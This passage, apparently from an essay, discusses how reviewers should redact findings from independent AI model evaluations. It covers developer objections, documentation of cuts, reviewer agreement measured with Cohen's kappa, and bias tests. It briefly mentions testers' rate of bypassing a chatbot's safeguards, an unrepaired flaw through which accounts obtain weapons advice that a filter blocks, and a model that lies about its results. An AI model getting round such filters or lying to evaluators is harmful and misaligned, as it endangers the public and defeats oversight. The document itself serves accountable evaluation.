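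Next, the developer says that readers will misunderstand the figure. Some probably will. A newspaper could report that the chatbot gives dangerous answers one time in eleven, when that was the success rate of trained people trying to get such answers. But this misunderstanding doesn't help an attacker, so the rule doesn't justify cutting the figure, and the evaluator can add the missing context. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is useful here, although it was designed for tests of knowledge. Under this checklist, a report should state which safeguards were active, give a point of comparison, state what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

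The developer can also publish its own reading. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for licensed bodies that would check AI systems. Under these rules, a company gets a defined opportunity to respond to the findings, a panel of other evaluators examines technical disputes, and unresolved issues stay visible in the record. If the developer shows that the draft is wrong, for instance because the testers counted five harmless answers as bypasses, the evaluator should correct the figure to 32 of 400. Nobody should record that correction as a redaction.

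A harder objection is that the reviewer lacks the expertise to see the danger. Suppose the developer's biologist says that a twelfth line of the hazardous transcript, which looks like a remark about ordinary equipment, corrects a mistake that defeats most beginners. The reviewer may not know whether this is true. The reviewer can use the rule to decide what to ask, but still needs expertise to judge the answer.

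The reviewer can send the line and the biologist's explanation to an independent specialist with permission to see both. The line should stay out until the specialist decides, because the reviewer can't take it back once it is public. The reviewer can publish the verdict and the rate in the meantime, since the dispute doesn't concern them. The specialist also needs a deadline, or the developer could keep a passage out indefinitely by claiming that nobody is qualified to judge it.

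Finally, the developer may threaten to end the evaluator's access. That threat is unrelated to what an attacker could do with any of the ten passages, and no rule about passages can resolve it. The threat is realistic. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbour. If the evaluator gives in, the reviewer should at least record "to keep access" as the reason.

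Some arrangements would weaken the threat. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend agreeing on access rights and legal protections before an assessment starts, and leaving editorial control with the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence", so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. Neither proposal helps an evaluator whose contract the developer can decline to renew.

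### What the reviewer should write down

A reviewer who records only "security" leaves nothing for anyone else to check. For the unrepaired flaw, a more useful record would be:

- **Actor:** anyone with an ordinary paid account, even without technical skill.
- **Harm:** getting weapons advice that the filter normally blocks. A search of public forums on 2 December found no mention of the flaw.
- **Smallest cut:** the name of the product feature and the sentence on how testers reached it.
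- **Expiry:** the repair or 1 March, whichever comes first.
- **Public note:** "We removed the location of one unrepaired flaw. This doesn't change our verdict, but readers can't tell which users the flaw affects."

The first four entries may have to stay private until the repair, because this description of the actor and harm is a clue. Readers can see from the public note, which appears immediately, that the cut is material for one purpose and not for another, which is more informative than "yes" or "no". The expiry date should take effect automatically, so that release doesn't depend on somebody remembering that the passage exists. If the developer wants more time, it should have to ask for it and give a reason.

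American classification rules already contain part of this. Under the executive order in force in 2006, information could stay classified only if an official could identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. That year the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, reported on why agencies had removed at least 25,315 records from the open shelves of the National Archives since 1995. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) shows that agencies had worked without adequate documentation or agreed standards.

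In one case, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) picked out some of the State Department intelligence records in a set of 55 boxes. When its staff examined these records closely, they proposed to withhold less than 1% in full and 68% in part, and to release the other 32% in full. The agency then had all of them withdrawn, along with a similar number of unclassified records, to hide which ones contained secrets.

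An AI developer could make the same argument for cutting harmless text as camouflage, since a lone redaction can itself be a clue. But the director of the Information Security Oversight Office wrote in the *ISOO Director's Message* (2006) that other officials, and even his own auditors, faced the "impossible task" of telling real secrets from decoys. A reviewer should therefore refuse to cut harmless text as cover. If a visible gap would reveal too much, the reviewer can rewrite the passage more generally and disclose at the front of the report that some passages are deliberately vague.

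Reviewers should record their search for what is already public, because redacting published information can backfire. The Federation of American Scientists describes how officials planned to redact eleven words from the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, even though an earlier release had included them. They dropped the redaction after an archivist warned that a persistent researcher would quickly find and publicise the earlier version. The audit likewise found that withdrawing a record sometimes increased the potential damage by drawing attention to it.

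### How much agreement is enough?

Records show why a reviewer made a decision, but not whether another reviewer would have made the same one. To test that, two reviewers can sort the same items independently. Suppose they sort 40 invented items. Both would withhold 8 and both would release 26. They disagree on the other 6, and each would withhold 3 that the other would release.

They agree on 34 of 40 items, or 85%. Some of that agreement would arise even if they ignored what the passages contained. Each of them withholds 11 items and releases 29, so two people choosing at random at those rates would both withhold an item about 8% of the time and both release it about 53% of the time. That makes 60% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

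κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. According to *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020), kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. It is 1 when they always agree.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for redaction, because reviewers will release most of an ordinary report. If two other reviewers both release 34 of the 40 items and each withholds a different 3 of the remaining 6, they also agree on 85% of the items, but they never agree on an item to withhold. Their kappa is about −0.08.

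Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly all the items belong in one category. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), the people labelling reviews agreed 95% of the time on average, but their kappa was only moderate. The paper recommends reporting kappa alongside the percentage of agreement and a measure less sensitive to this problem. It also gives the usual verbal scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so the first pair of reviewers only just reaches that level.

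The label given to the two reviewers' agreement shouldn't reassure anyone much, because with only 40 items, the 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.90. At least one reviewer wanted to withhold each of 14 items, and both wanted to withhold 8 of them. On the other 6, a developer that could choose its reviewer might get a different answer, and those could easily be the items it cares about most. Anyone running such a test should publish the kinds of item that caused splits as well as the score. Six unrelated splits might just mean that the reviewers were tired, but six splits over topic breakdowns would point to a fixable gap in the rule.

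### When officials review the same text twice

Real reviewers have produced figures close to the invented ones. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2020), two attorneys expert in freedom-of-information law sorted 447 paragraphs from the White House files of Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice. They were looking for text covered by an exemption that protects officials' internal deliberations. They agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83%, with a kappa of 0.67.

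One attorney would have withheld 166 paragraphs and the other 229, and the second was stricter in 69 of their 75 disagreements. Many of the disagreements involved "talking points" written for officials' public appearances, a kind of document on which courts have disagreed. The attorneys then met and settled every difference, mostly by withholding more. Their agreed version withheld 222 paragraphs. If reviewers of AI reports behaved the same way, a committee might be more consistent than a single reviewer but also withhold more.

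The attorneys had an easier job than a reviewer of AI findings would. To keep the exercise simple, they did not ask whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm, the question the candidate rule depends on. They also sorted whole paragraphs and didn't have to find the smallest cut within one.

Decisions about harm can vary a great deal, at least in the cases that critics of secrecy have collected. One official reviewed the same White House message twice within weeks and deleted different text each time, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nonprofit that obtains and publishes government documents. Both times he classified the deleted text as "Secret", meaning that its release would cause serious damage to national security.

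The Archive also describes a memo on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. The government released it in full in 2001. In 2003 a reviewer removed the final paragraph on national security grounds. In 2007 another reviewer restored that paragraph and instead removed a section on the first page that expressed doubts about the death toll. In 2012, when the full memo had been public for 11 years, another version restored that section and removed the final paragraph again.

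Reviewers also disagreed about a 1969 memo on nuclear alert plans. Unredacted (2020) reports that Pentagon reviewers withheld almost all of it, although an interagency appeals panel had released it in full in 2009. These examples show that reviewers can treat the same text very differently, but not how often they do. Advocates of openness chose the examples because they were striking, and nobody collects the documents that were treated the same way both times.

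The 2006 audit is better evidence on frequency because the auditors drew a sample. They checked 1,353 of the withdrawn records and judged that 64% clearly met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The share that clearly met the standard ranged from 50% to 98%, depending on which agency's effort had removed the records. The director was disappointed that trained classifiers with up-to-date guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time".

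His conclusion is a little too broad. The sample included only records that someone had chosen to pull from public shelves, which are likely to be more contentious than ordinary documents. It also can't show how many dangerous records the agencies missed. But the range from 50% to 98% suggests that the error rate depends heavily on how an organisation reviews records, and the auditors thought the most significant deficiency was the lack of standards for those reviews.

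Asking reviewers more specific questions may help them agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment system for AI agents, eight people rated threats by answering a fixed set of narrow questions about each one, and the researchers calculated the severity level from the answers. Pairs of raters ended up at the same level about 92% of the time, though that figure isn't corrected for chance. A redaction form could similarly ask separate questions about who could use a passage, what they could use it for, what is already public, and how much work the passage would save them.

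Scoring separate factors doesn't always make reviewers agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts scored AI systems' answers about mental health on separate factors and agreed poorly on all of them. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. They disagreed mainly because they held different clinical principles, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Two biologists might likewise agree on what a passage says but differ over how cautious to be, and a better form wouldn't resolve that.

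### The reversed-result test

Two reviewers can agree perfectly and both be biased. If both work for the developer's communications department, they might withhold the same embarrassing passages every time, giving a kappa of 1. Detecting this bias takes a different experiment, in which the organisers write two versions of one report, one with favourable results and one with unfavourable, and give each version to different reviewers. If the reviewers are deciding only on danger, they should withhold about as much from both versions.

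In an invented trial with 40 items, reviewers of the unfavourable version withhold 14 and reviewers of the favourable version withhold 6. This gap suggests that reviewers are withholding items because they are damaging, but the organisers would have to rule out other explanations before concluding that.

Both versions must contain equally dangerous material. Turning successful prompts into failed ones, for example, would produce a gap even among fair reviewers. The organisers should keep the working prompts, the hazardous lines and the unrepaired flaw identical, and reverse only facts such as the length of the testing window, the comparison with a rival, and whether the model lied or admitted its mistake. They can then check whether the extra cuts fall on the reversed items.

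Some reviewers are also stricter than others. The two attorneys who read Kagan's files withheld 37% and 51% of the paragraphs, a gap of 14 percentage points on identical text. The invented gap is 20 points (35% against 15%), so if each version had only one reviewer, a difference in strictness could explain most of it. Chance could also explain it. If the results made no difference and every decision were independent, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time. The organisers would need to randomly assign several reviewers to each version, and preferably use more than one report.

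Reviewers will probably show some bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment on medical decisions, examines people's tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Similarly, *Peer review and the publication process* cites evidence that scientific referees tend to accept papers that confirm established theories and reject papers that don't.

People may be worse at judging work about themselves. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, researchers asked authors to rate the quality of the reviews their own papers had received on a seven-point scale. Reviews that recommended acceptance scored about 1.4 points higher on average than those that recommended rejection, even though the authors had nothing explicit to gain from their ratings. A developer's employee deciding on redactions usually does have something to gain, and might sincerely believe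 that an unflattering paragraph is dangerous to publish.

One remedy is to decide before anyone knows the result. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* proposes withholding results from scientific referees so that they judge only the method. An evaluator and a developer could similarly agree before testing that the report will include the overall rate, the testing window and any comparison with a rival, and that it will leave out working prompts until the developer has made a repair. This would settle perhaps half of the ten items in the invented report, but not the unrepaired flaw, which nobody could describe in advance.

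Nobody appears to have published either kind of test for AI evaluation findings. The closest is probably METR's second opinion on Anthropic's five redactions, but METR already knew what Anthropic had cut and why, so its general agreement is weak evidence of what it would have cut on its own. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting on outside assessments is inconsistent even within a single developer. Inconsistent redaction could be one cause, but the assessments themselves also differ, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributes.

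Such a test would be fairly easy to run. The organisers could use old reports and replace the hazardous passages with harmless text labelled as dangerous, although this would test only whether reviewers respond to the labels consistently. To test whether reviewers can recognise a danger, the organisers would need real material and reviewers with permission to see it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do, so that people can't take extra care when they are being tested. A government institute that reviews reports from several developers could do the same with redaction requests, and could have a second reviewer re-sort a random sample of its real decisions each year.
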